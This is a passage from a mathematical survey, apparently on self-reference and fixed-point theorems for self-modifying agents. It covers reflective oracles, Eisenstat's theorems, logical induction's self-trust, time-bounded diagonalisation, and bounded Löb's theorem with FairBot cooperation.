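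In ordinary mathematics, Cantor's proof shows that there is no surjection from the whole numbers onto the reals. Given a sequence of reals $a_0, a_1, \ldots$, we construct a real that is not in it by choosing smaller and smaller intervals, each of which avoids the next member of the sequence. Starting from $[0,1]$, we can move to $[0, 1/5]$ if $a_0 > 2/5$, and to $[4/5, 1]$ if $a_0 < 3/5$. If $a_0 = 1/2$, both moves are possible. A program that works from approximations to $a_0$ may select either interval depending on which approximations it receives, so it can produce different reals for the same sequence.

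We could remove the ambiguity by always preferring the first move when it is available, which uses the law of excluded middle, or by making all the choices with the axiom of choice. Neither principle holds in Bauer and Hanson's topos, which they build from a sequence $\mu$ discovered by Joseph Miller. If a program computes a number in $[0,1]$ from a description of $\mu$, and every description gives the same number, then that number is already a term of $\mu$. Cantor's procedure doesn't lead to a contradiction, because its result depends on the description.

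The flip map on yes and no has no such ambiguity. Cantor's proof that no list contains every sequence of 0s and 1s remains valid in the topos, so no numbering of agents there covers every policy that answers yes or no, even though one numbering covers every policy that gives probabilities.

This shows that Lawvere's hypothesis can hold for probabilities when the admitted maps are those of a suitable topos. It doesn't solve Garrabrant's problem, which concerns topological spaces in ordinary mathematics. Bauer and Hanson prove that in their topos no map from the reals to the reals has a jump, but leave open whether all such maps are continuous.

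Viewed from outside the topos, the agents have only the policies that some program can compute from $\mu$ regardless of how $\mu$ is described. There are only countably many such policies, so most sequences of probabilities aren't among them. An ordinary program also can't run the agents, because $\mu$ isn't computable. If it were, a program could produce one fixed description of $\mu$ and apply Cantor's procedure to it. The result would be a computable number in $[0,1]$ that is not in $\mu$, which is impossible because $\mu$ contains every such number.

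The sequence $\mu$ is also a kind of fixed point. If program $n$ computes the same number in $[0,1]$ from every description of $\mu$, that number is entry $n$ of $\mu$. Each such entry therefore depends on the whole sequence, including itself. Bauer and Hanson's derivation of Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's thus starts from a fixed point that Miller had to find first.

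## Reflective oracles and probabilistic self-trust

Eisenstat's answer to Garrabrant's problem relies on reflective oracles. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced them so that programs could predict one another. The oracles avoid the diagonal contradiction by sometimes answering at random.

### Which questions the oracle answers

Consider programs that can toss coins and query an oracle $O$. A query consists of a program $M$ and a rational number $p$, and asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. $M$ may itself query $O$. The oracle is *reflective* if it satisfies two conditions for every $M$ that outputs 0 or 1 with no chance of running forever:

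- If $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, the oracle answers yes.
- If $M$ outputs 1 with probability less than $p$, the oracle answers no.

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer yes with any fixed probability. Its answers to separate calls are independent, even when the calls repeat the same query.

The flip map shows why the oracle needs this freedom. Suppose $M$ queries the oracle on whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $1/2$, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $r$, then $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1 - r$.

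- If $1 - r > 1/2$, the oracle must answer yes, so $r = 1$ and $1 - r = 0$, a contradiction.
- If $1 - r < 1/2$, the oracle must answer no, so $r = 0$ and $1 - r = 1$, a contradiction.
- If $1 - r = 1/2$, the oracle may answer at random, and $r = 1/2$ is consistent.

Every reflective oracle therefore answers yes to this query with probability 0.5. If $M$ uses the threshold 0.9 instead, the same argument gives $1 - r = 0.9$, so the oracle answers yes with probability 0.1.

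The oracle is not allowed to randomise at other thresholds. If it tossed a coin for every query, its answers would never lead to a contradiction, but they would reveal nothing about the programs. Because each program has only one threshold at which the answer can be random, we can find the program's output probability to any precision by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

The two conditions do not determine a unique oracle. Suppose $M$ queries the oracle with the same question about itself, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Then $r$ can be 0, $1/2$ or 1, and different reflective oracles may give different values.

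### Existence by Kakutani's theorem

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists by treating the oracle's answers and the programs' outputs as one object and finding a fixed point. A program here includes the current contents of its memory, so a program that has run for one step counts as a different program.

1. A candidate assigns a number $q(M, p)$ between 0 and 1 to every query and a number $v(M)$ between 0 and 1 to every program. These are the proposed probabilities that the oracle answers yes and that $M$ outputs 1. The candidates form a compact, convex set in an infinite-dimensional space.
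2. Each candidate has a set of permitted revisions. The revised $q(M, p)$ must be 1 if $v(M) > p$ and 0 if $v(M) < p$, and it can be anything from 0 to 1 if $v(M) = p$.
3. The revised $v(M)$ comes from the first step of $M$. It is 1 if $M$ halts with output 1, and 0 if $M$ halts with output 0. If $M$ tosses a coin, it is the average of $v$ over the two programs that may result. If $M$ queries the oracle, it is the average weighted by $q$.
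4. The set of revisions is never empty, and it is convex. Its graph is closed, because if $v(M) > p$ holds in the limit, it already holds from some point on, and at equality every value is permitted.
5. Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinite dimensions then gives a candidate that is one of its own revisions. By induction on the number of steps, $v(M)$ is the true output probability of every $M$ that is sure to output 0 or 1, so $q$ describes a reflective oracle.

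If the oracle had to answer yes or no with certainty at equality, the only permitted values there would be 0 and 1. That set isn't convex, so the proof would fail, as it must, because no such oracle exists.

The fixed point guarantees less for a program $M$ that may run forever. The oracle must answer yes if $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, and no if $M$ outputs 0 with probability greater than $1 - p$. If neither condition holds, the oracle can give either answer, so its answers about a program that never halts can be arbitrary.

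### Choosing a successor with one query

An agent can use the oracle to maximise expected utility. Suppose the greenhouse agent can keep control or hand over to a successor. Utility is 1 if the plants survive and 0 if they die. Fallenstein and colleagues would define a program $E$ that simulates the world under both choices, obtains utilities $u_0$ for keeping control and $u_1$ for handing over, and outputs 1 with probability $(u_1 - u_0 + 1)/2$. The agent asks the oracle whether $E$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $1/2$, and hands over if the answer is yes. If the plants survive with probability 0.9 under the successor and 0.8 if the agent keeps control, $E$ outputs 1 with probability 0.55, so the agent hands over. If the two choices are equally good, the oracle's answer may be random, but either choice is then optimal.

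The successor's code can be completely different from the agent's. Löb's obstacle does not arise because the agent needs no proof that the successor reasons soundly. However, the agent needs an accurate model of the greenhouse, and the simulation must halt. If the successor might run forever, the oracle's answer could be worthless.

When several agents choose in this way, their probabilities form a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove the converse, that every Nash equilibrium of such a game arises from some reflective oracle. In Matching Pennies, each agent shows heads with probability $1/2$. The oracle randomises at the point where a best response would have to jump, so these agents play exact best responses, which no space of continuous policies could guarantee.

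### Eisenstat's theorems

A table of all agents requires every program to give an answer, but some programs run forever. Eisenstat solves this with what he calls the *totalising lemma*, which converts any program $M$ into one that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 and 1 each with at least the probability that $M$ does.

The new program starts with the interval $[0, 1]$. In each round, instead of running $M$, it asks the oracle whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than the interval's midpoint, and then tosses a fair coin. On heads, it stops and outputs 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. On tails, it continues with the upper half of the interval after a yes and the lower half after a no.

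Suppose $M$ outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise.

| round | midpoint | answer | output if the program stops | probability of stopping here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | no | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.625 | yes | 1 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | yes | 1 | 1/16 |

The chance of output 1 is $1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + \dots$, which is the binary expansion of 0.7. The new program therefore has the same output probabilities as $M$ and takes two rounds on average, however long $M$ runs. If $M$ has some chance of running forever, the oracle's answers determine how the new program divides that chance between 0 and 1.

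Let $E(i, n)$ be the probability that the repaired version of program $i$ outputs 1 on input $n$. A map $g$ from whole numbers to $[0, 1]$ is *oracle-computable* if some program with access to $O$ outputs 1 with probability $g(n)$ and 0 with probability $1 - g(n)$ on every input $n$. By Eisenstat's first theorem, every oracle-computable map is a row of the table $E$. If program $i$ computes $g$, its repaired version outputs 1 with probability at least $g(n)$ and 0 with probability at least $1 - g(n)$. These lower bounds add up to 1, so both are exact and $E(i, n) = g(n)$.

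The table is itself oracle-computable, so both the representation hypothesis and closure hold. Lawvere's proof therefore gives a fixed point for every map from $[0, 1]$ to itself that a program can compute using the oracle. Ordinary programs have no such table because none of them can make the repair.

Some policies still have no code. Let $g(n)$ be 1 if $E(n, n) < 1/2$ and 0 otherwise. If $g$ had a code $c$, then $E(c, c)$ would be 1 exactly when it is less than $1/2$, which is impossible. So no program computes $g$. The obvious program, which asks the oracle about $E(n, n)$ and gives the opposite answer, fails because it answers at random on its own code.

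The second theorem is the ubiquitous version. Let $e$ be an oracle-computable map that assigns a policy to each code. Eisenstat shows that some code $i$ has the policy that $e$ assigns to it:

1. A computable function $s$ turns each $i$ into a program $s(i)$ that always answers and has policy $e(i)$.
2. By the recursion theorem, some program $i$ behaves exactly like $s(i)$.
3. Program $i$ therefore always answers, so the repair leaves its probabilities unchanged, and row $i$ of the table is $e(i)$.

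As in the topological version, every computable self-modification therefore leaves some agent's policy unchanged. For the flip map, this agent answers yes with probability $1/2$ on every question. Every agent here answers, so the fixed point can't be a program that never answers, as it could be in Kleene's setting. FairBot and UnfairBot exist here for the same reason.

Eisenstat also derives Brouwer's theorem. An ordinary oracle can store a description of any continuous map from a cube to itself, and there is a reflective oracle for programs that also have access to that description. Lawvere's proof then gives a fixed point of the map. Eisenstat calls the derivation circular because the proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's.

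### What a computer can approximate

No program can compute a reflective oracle. Suppose one could estimate, to within $1/3$, the probability that the oracle answers yes to any query. Then we could write a program that estimates this probability for the query "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than $1/2$?" It outputs 0 if the estimate is above $1/2$ and 1 otherwise. This program is deterministic, so the oracle must answer the query correctly with certainty. An estimate within $1/3$ is accurate enough to identify that answer, so the program does the opposite, which is a contradiction. A program that queries the oracle once and does the opposite of its answer causes no contradiction, because a single random answer doesn't determine the probability of a yes.

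Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) prove in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*. This means that a program can produce a sequence of guesses for each query that converges to the oracle's probability, but no one can compute how long to wait for a given accuracy.

Their program searches through tables. A table for stage $k$ assigns a multiple of $2^{-k}$ to each of the first $k$ queries. The search runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps and rejects the table if the outputs so far contradict it. Otherwise it looks for a table for stage $k + 1$ that changes the old entries by at most $2^{-k-1}$, and goes back a stage if there is none. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the search returns to it only finitely often and eventually settles on one. The proof that the search never runs out of tables uses the earlier existence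 theorem, so it doesn't remove the circularity from Eisenstat's derivation, although Leike and colleagues describe it as a constructive proof of existence.

An agent that has to act now can use only the table for some stage $k$. Consider a program that computes this table, looks up whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than $1/2$, and does the opposite of what the entry says. The table's entry for this question must be either missing or wrong. Later stages correct the error once they run the program long enough, but the same construction gives a new program that defeats each later table.

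The loss from an error depends on its size. If two players of Matching Pennies bet a dollar and each shows heads with a probability within 0.01 of $1/2$, neither can gain more than about two cents on average by changing strategy. But until the search settles, an entry may be completely wrong without the agent being able to tell.

Different agents also need to use the same oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each wants to choose the same side as the other. One reflective oracle makes both keep left and another makes both keep right. If the drivers consult different oracles, they collide, even though both oracles are consistent. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) calls the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify, and suggests that it may be more reasonable for members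 of a common culture or for parts of one mind. For a self-modifying agent, the assumption means that the agent can change anything about itself except the oracle its successor uses.

### Agents that learn about one another

So far each agent has known the others' programs. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer studied players who have to learn how the others behave in a game repeated forever. If each player acts optimally on its beliefs, and those beliefs give positive probability to what the others actually do, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. This condition on the beliefs is called a *grain of truth*.

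The condition is hard to satisfy because the other players are also learning, so the class of policies must contain the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Leike and colleagues give a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each $t$, the class contains the policy that cooperates until step $t$ or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. This class contains a best response to any beliefs about it, but no longer does if we add the policy that copies the opponent's last action.

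The class of all computable policies fails too, since an agent that considers all of them is generally not computable. A reflective oracle avoids this problem, because the totalising lemma lets us list all oracle-computable policies, and a weighted mixture of them is also oracle-computable. A best response to the mixture is oracle-computable too, because the agent can compare the values of two actions with one query. Every such agent therefore assigns positive probability to the others, even though they are as powerful as it is.

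Some of these policies have to randomise. Suppose that at each step $t$, a policy queries the oracle on whether program $t$ is more likely to take action 1 than action 0, then takes action 0 if the answer is yes and action 1 if it is no. Every deterministic policy in the class is some program $t$, so this policy differs from each of them at some step. Nachbar's earlier impossibility theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that a class contains a deterministic substitute for each randomising policy.

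A grain of truth does not guarantee good play when the players don't know the game. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two players of Matching Pennies each believe that any departure from a fixed routine will probably bring zero reward forever. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and its opponent always shows heads. The opponent wins only a third of the rounds and could do much better, but its belief keeps it from trying anything else.

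Leike and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that hypothesis for a while, then picks again. If all players do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1 in any computable game. The guarantee compares each agent's strategy only with the best one still available. If the greenhouse agent kills the plants while exploring, all its later actions may be equally good, in which case it satisfies the guarantee from then on whatever it does.

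Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, report that it had not correctly proved the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting. They supply a proof for known repeated games and find that the players don't need to know that the others are also Bayesian. They also extend the oracle to more than two actions. All these policies are limit-computable, but the theorems apply only to the limiting policies, not to an agent that must act on its current approximation at each step.

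### Agents that predict themselves

An agent can also be uncertain about its own future actions. Wyeth and colleagues study Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that Catt and others proposed in 2023. AIXI plans its future actions, whereas Self-AIXI predicts them from beliefs about its own policy and chooses only the best next action given those predictions. Catt and others assumed that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class of policies it considers possible. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a class that satisfies this assumption. They don't prove that Self-AIXI comes to act optimally, because the existing argument needs a further condition that no one has verified for any such class.

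*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) models the agent as part of the world it predicts. The agent holds beliefs about whole "universes", each of which describes the environment and the agent together, including how the agent learns. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions of its observations and its own actions converge to the truth. The paper uses reflective oracles to obtain a class of universes that satisfies this condition and contains every computable universe.

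This affects how an agent treats a copy of itself. In FairBot's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues consider only what their action causes. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the copy does, so both defect and get 0. An agent in the new framework treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's. If it is sure that the copy will choose as it does, it expects 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so it cooperates. Reflective oracles are compatible with both decision rules, so they don't determine which is right.

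A universe includes the agent's own development, so the convergence of predictions can cover changes to the agent's code, as long as the process that produces the changes belongs to a universe in the class and the predictor itself survives them. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that their agents approach an equilibrium in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs. This is weaker than responding optimally to the facts, since an agent may remain wrong about actions it never takes.

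### Probabilities for truth

The same relaxation at a single threshold gives a way around Tarski's theorem on truth. Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013) replaced truth with probability in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Let $\mathbb{P}(\varphi)$ be the probability that an agent assigns to the sentence $\varphi$, and add a symbol $P$ to the language so that sentences can mention these probabilities. They proved that some coherent assignment $\mathbb{P}$ gives probability 1 to every axiom and satisfies, for all sentences $\varphi$ and rational numbers $a$ and $b$,
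$$a < \mathbb{P}(\varphi) < b \quad \text{implies} \quad \mathbb{P}\big(a < P(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) < b\big) = 1.$$
The agent therefore knows its own probabilities to within any positive margin, but may be uncertain or wrong about their exact values. The proof again uses the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem.

Let $L$ be a sentence equivalent to "$P(\ulcorner L \urcorner) < 1/2$". If $\mathbb{P}(L)$ were less than $1/2$, the agent would be certain of this, and so certain of $L$. If it were greater, the agent would be certain that $L$ is false. So $\mathbb{P}(L) = 1/2$, and the agent gives even odds on whether its probability for $L$ is below $1/2$.

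This theorem concerns an agent's knowledge of its present beliefs, not whether those beliefs are reliable. Trust would require something like "given that I assign $\varphi$ at least $1/2$, its probability is at least $1/2$", which fails for $L$ because $L$ is false if $P(\ulcorner L \urcorner)$ is at least $1/2$. The theorem also has no notion of time. It applies to a later self only if that self has exactly the same assignment $\mathbb{P}$, so it doesn't cover one that has learned something or changed its code. No program can compute such an assignment, because the assignment must give probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and 0 to every refutable sentence.

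### Trust in later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a program that revises its probabilities for logical sentences each day as it finds more proofs. The paper treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. The program is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. Unlike a reflective oracle, a logical inductor can be computable, although the known construction is far too slow to use.

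A logical inductor's current expectations come to agree with what it expects to expect later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives an example showing that an agent can have this kind of agreement without trusting its later self. Suppose an agent gives a sentence probability 0.5, and expects that its later self will be certain of the sentence if it is false and certain of its negation if it is true. The expected value of its later probability is also 0.5, which matches its current probability, but the agent expects its later self to be completely wrong.

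The self-trust theorem rules this out. Let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence under consideration on day $n$, let $f(n)$ be a later day, and let $p$ be a probability. Define a weight $I_n$ that is 0 if the agent's probability for $\varphi_n$ on day $f(n)$ is at most $p$, rises steadily to 1 as that probability goes from $p$ to $p + \delta$, and stays at 1 above that. The theorem is that
$$\mathbb{E}_n\big(\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n) \cdot I_n\big) \gtrsim p \cdot \mathbb{E}_n(I_n),$$
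where $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the expectation on day $n$, $\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 otherwise, and $\gtrsim$ means that any shortfall approaches 0 as $n$ grows. Roughly, conditional on its later self giving $\varphi_n$ a probability clearly above $p$, the agent now gives $\varphi_n$ a probability of at least about $p$.

Sentences like $L$ make the gradual weight necessary. Let $\varphi_n$ state that its own probability on day $f(n)$ will be less than $1/2$, and let $p = 1/2$. If $\varphi_n$ is true, $I_n$ is 0, so the left side is 0. The inequality then requires the expected weight to approach 0, which it does if the later probability stays close enough to $1/2$. If the weight instead jumped from 0 to 1 at $1/2$, a later probability slightly above $1/2$ would get weight 1, and the inequality could fail.

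The later self in this theorem is the same program after more computation. The agent doesn't have to predict its later beliefs or prove that they will be sound. However, the theorem covers only beliefs, and it gives no bound on how long the shortfall takes to become small.

The self-trust theorem also doesn't cover a later self with new code. Suppose the agent plans to replace its program with one that reports $1 - p$ whenever the old program would have reported $p$. If the agent now gives a sentence probability 0.9, it will come to expect the replacement to report about 0.1, because the change is simple enough to reason about. It can therefore see that it shouldn't take the new program's reports at face value. The theorem gives the agent no such expectation for an arbitrary new program, so the agent has to judge that program as it would any other computation.

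## Limits on time and memory: when the self-reference breaks and when it returns

An agent on a real computer has a fixed amount of memory and usually has to answer before a deadline. Both limits change what the diagonal arguments imply, and the simplest change follows from a counting argument.

A memory of $n$ bits has $2^n$ states. A self-modification sends each state to a state, so there are $(2^n)^{2^n}$ self-modifications. With 3 bits there are 8 states and $8^8 = 16{,}777{,}216$ self-modifications. If the agent uses its own states as names, it can name at most 8 of these self-modifications. No finite agent with more than one state can name all its self-modifications in this way.

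To describe an arbitrary self-modification, we have to list the replacement for every state, which takes $n \cdot 2^n$ bits for an agent with $n$ bits of memory. That is 24 bits for the 3-bit agent, but about 4 gigabytes for a 30-bit agent. Nearly all of these maps are patternless tables that no designer would want. The flip map changes only one bit, so a one-line program describes it whether the memory has 3 bits or 3 billion. An agent needs names only for the modifications that short programs describe, and a megabyte of memory can hold a million-character program, so the number of possible maps is not by itself a practical limit.

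It also does not explain why a finite agent escapes the diagonal argument. The modified diagonal program, "run program $x$ on its own text and give the opposite answer", is also short enough to fit easily into a modest memory. If it always answered yes or no within the agent's limits, it would contradict its own answer when run on its own text. It must therefore exceed those limits, so the closure assumption fails.

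### Why a checker needs more time than the agent

Suppose every agent has $T$ steps to answer, and an agent that misses the deadline counts as giving no answer. A checker can find out what an agent does by simulating it for $T$ steps, but it also needs steps to look up each instruction, update its copy of the agent's memory and keep count. *On the Existence of Weak One-Way Functions* (2016) gives the standard bound for Turing machines. Simulating $t$ steps takes at most $c \cdot t \log t$ steps, where $c$ depends on the simulated machine.

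No checker that is right about all agents can avoid this running time on every agent. Let $V$ be such a checker, and let $q$ be a contrary agent that runs $V$ on its own text and then makes the prediction false. If $V$ finished early enough for $q$ to reverse the verdict before the deadline, $V$ would be wrong about $q$. So $V$ needs at least $T$ steps on $q$, minus the few that $q$ uses to obtain its text and reverse the verdict. As a result, $q$ misses its deadline, and $V$ can correctly report that $q$ gives no answer in time.

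*A Turing test for free will* (2013) concludes that any general method of predicting what agents with $T$ steps will decide must sometimes take longer than $T$ steps. Many individual agents are still easy to predict.

In 1965 Hartmanis and Stearns used the same idea to prove the *time hierarchy theorem*, which states that programs with sufficiently more time can decide more questions. For example, some questions can be decided in exponential time but not in polynomial time. The proof uses a diagonal machine that reads a program's text followed by a row of zeros, runs the program on this whole input for exponentially many steps, and gives the opposite answer. Suppose a polynomial-time program $M$ always gave the same answer as the diagonal machine. With enough zeros after the text of $M$, the exponential time limit exceeds the time $M$ needs, so the diagonal machine finishes running $M$ and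 gives the opposite answer, which is a contradiction. *A negative answer to the final question in "Les petits cailloux"* (2026) proves this separation even for machines whose basic operations no ordinary program can compute, because the universal machine only has to apply the same operations as the machine it simulates.

The flip therefore works against programs that have less time than the one doing the flipping. This limits how many times a chain of self-modifying agents can check successors by simulation. Suppose checking a run takes twice as many steps as the run itself. An agent with a million steps can check a successor that uses half a million, which can check one that uses a quarter of a million, and after twenty handovers less than one step remains. The chain of successors with weaker and weaker theories ended in a similar way.

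### A chain of longer observations

In *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain*, Sung (2026) treats the overhead of self-simulation as a process that approaches a fixed point without reaching it. The record for a machine $M$ has one entry for each step: 1 if $M$ has halted by that step, 0 if it hasn't, and $\bot$ if we don't yet know. An operator $F$ extends the record by one observation. Applying $F$ repeatedly to the empty record gives a chain of records, each containing the one before. Sung concludes that no record made in bounded time is a fixed point of $F$, and that the limit of the chain, which has an entry for every step, is the least fixed point.

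This is correct if $M$ never halts, because one more observation always adds a 0. If $M$ does halt, the paper's definitions conflict. Sung requires every entry after the first 1 in a record to be 1, since a halted machine stays halted, but $F$ fills in only one entry at a time. If $M$ halts at step 2, the third observation gives $0, 0, 1, \bot, \bot, \ldots$, which is not a valid record under that definition. We can repair $F$ by letting it fill in the later entries too. The third record is then $0, 0, 1, 1, 1, \ldots$, and $F$ leaves it unchanged. With this repair, the chain goes on forever exactly when $M$ never halts.

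Sung also claims that a machine with time bound $T$ can't decide whether it halts within $T$ steps. The program "print yes" is a counterexample, since it halts at once and its answer is correct. Sung assumes that the only way to learn what a machine does is to run it, which is false for some machines. The contrary agent $q$ supports a different claim, that no checker with about $T$ steps is right about every machine.

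The limit of the chain is also easier to compute than Sung suggests. Running $M$ for $k$ steps gives entry $k$, so one short program computes the whole record, entry by entry. But no program can determine, for every $M$, whether a 1 ever appears. Finally, Sung derives the slowness of self-simulation from Lawvere's theorem, arguing that a machine's states can't represent all functions on those states. Counting shows that this is true of machines of any speed, so it can't explain why self-simulation is slow.

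### Short proofs about long computations

No computer could finish running the program "count to $10^{100}$, then answer yes", but a proof of a few lines shows that it answers yes. An agent that searches for proofs can therefore learn the result of a computation much longer than its own search. The agent can itself be part of that computation, so self-reference returns even with limited time and memory.

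In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, where $\Box_k\varphi$ now means that $\varphi$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters. The proof system must be able to represent every computable function, write the number $k$ in about $\lg k$ symbols (where $\lg$ is the logarithm to base 2), and use abbreviations.

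A function $E$ bounds the cost of verifying a proof inside the system. If $\varphi$ has a proof of $k$ characters, then $\Box_k\varphi$ has a proof of at most $E(k)$ characters, and the system must be able to prove this about itself:
$$\vdash \Box_k\varphi \to \Box_{E(k)}\Box_k\varphi.$$

Let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$, and let $f$ be a computable function that grows faster than $E(c \lg k)$ for every constant $c$. Critch's theorem is that if
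$$\vdash \forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k)\big),$$
then there is a threshold $\hat{k}$ such that $\vdash \forall k > \hat{k}\;\, p(k)$.

The growth condition excludes cases in which the assumption holds vacuously. If $f(k) = 0$, no proof of $p(k)$ fits in the budget, so the assumption holds for every $p$, including false ones. The same happens whenever the budget is too small to write down $k$. The proof follows Löb's argument and keeps track of lengths. Joining two proofs gives a proof whose length is the sum of their lengths plus a constant, and passing from $\Box\psi$ to $\Box\Box\psi$ increases the length according to $E$. The growth condition ensures that the combined proof fits in the budget when $k$ is large.

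Anyone applying the theorem should check the exact form of this condition. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, restate the theorem for linear $E$ and require only that $f(k)$ exceed $c \lg k$ for some positive $c$. If $c is very small, the budget is again too short to write $k$, so the restated theorem would imply false statements. Their applications are unaffected because they use $f(k) = k$ or $f(k) = k/2$. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points to another gap, which he calls internal domination. Critch's proof uses the comparison of lengths inside the proof system, so the system itself has to prove that $f(k)$ is eventually large enough, and this still has to be shown for a specific system.

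### Two agents that each wait for a proof

Critch applies the theorem to a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's text. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Garrabrant's FairBot matched its opponent's probability of cooperating. Critch's FairBot$_k$ instead searches all proofs of up to $k$ characters for one showing that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

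When FairBot$_k$ meets a copy of itself, each seems to wait for the other until both searches run out and both defect. Critch and colleagues put an equivalent question to about 100 computer science students and faculty, and around 95% predicted defection. The bounded theorem gives the opposite answer:

1. Let $p(k)$ be the statement "FairBot$_k$ cooperates with FairBot$_k$".
2. If $p(k)$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters, both copies find it and cooperate, so $p(k)$ is true.
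3. The proof system can establish line 2 from the program's text, so it proves $\Box_k\,p(k) \to p(k)$ for every $k$.
4. If $E$ is linear, $f(k) = k$ satisfies the growth condition. So $p(k)$ holds for every sufficiently large $k$, and the two copies cooperate.

The same argument can produce a bad outcome. Critch and colleagues call an agent CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") if it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. CUPOD looks more generous than FairBot, but swapping the two actions in the argument shows that two copies with a large budget defect against each other. In both cases, the agents take the action that a proof would trigger.

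As long as the proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It can also cooperate with opponents that aren't exact copies of it. An agent that compares program texts and cooperates only with an exact copy would defect if either program gained a comment. Critch proves that two agents with different programs cooperate, for large budgets, if each cooperates whenever a proof within its budget shows that the other does. Each budget must include an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's program. So both agents can rewrite themselves and still cooperate if the new versions meet these conditions.

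Finding the proof is a separate problem. An alphabetical search is hopeless, because an alphabet of 64 characters gives about $4 \times 10^{180}$ texts of 100 characters. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If the designers put the right proof first in the list, both agents finish in a fraction of a second. This works best when the designers know in advance what kind of opponent to expect. Critch and colleagues leave open whether present-day proof software could make two FairBots cooperate on an ordinary computer.

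Some agents avoid proofs by simulating the opponent and copying its action. Two such agents would simulate each other forever, but as Levine explains, the recursion stops if each has a small probability of acting without simulating. If that probability is 5% and the agents cooperate when they don't simulate, the nested simulations end after 20 levels on average, and both agents cooperate.

### A machine-checked version

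Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replaced the list of conditions on the proof system with one concrete system, Peano arithmetic with two constants for the actions and an axiom stating that one of them is 0 and the other 1. They formalised the system, the programs and the outcomes of the games in Lean 4, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. AI models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. This does not affect the validity of the proofs, but readers still have to check that the ten definitions the results depend on mean what they should.

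Critch and colleagues assumed that $E$ is linear, meaning that verifying a proof inside the system makes it longer by at most a constant factor. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove that the length is bounded by a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the original proof. The proof of this bound takes up 96,000 of the lines. The weaker bound is enough because the argument applies $E$ only to proofs whose length is at most a power of $\lg k$, and every power of $\lg k$ is smaller than $k$ once $k$ is large enough.

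"Eventually" may mean only at a very large $k$. $(\lg k)^{16}$ is larger than $k$ from $k = 3$ until about $k = 3 \times 10^{32}$. The real threshold could be far lower, since degree 16 is only an upper bound. But the formal proof doesn't show that two FairBots cooperate for even one budget that a computer could use, and Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem.

Duclaux and colleagues also applied a form of the flip map to whole programs. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in the text of FairBot$_k$, including in the statement it tries to prove, gives CUPOD with the same budget. Critch and colleagues had left open what these two programs do against each other. In the concrete system, exchanging the two actions in every line of a proof gives another proof of the same length, so a program and its flipped version always take opposite actions against each other.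 Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the budget.

They also found an error in the earlier work. The agent DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues stated that it cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. But a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects leads directly to a proof of its condition for defecting. By the bounded theorem, DIMCID with a large budget therefore defects against every program, even if its designers meant the condition only as a precaution against exploitation.

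### What it costs to prove that a search fails

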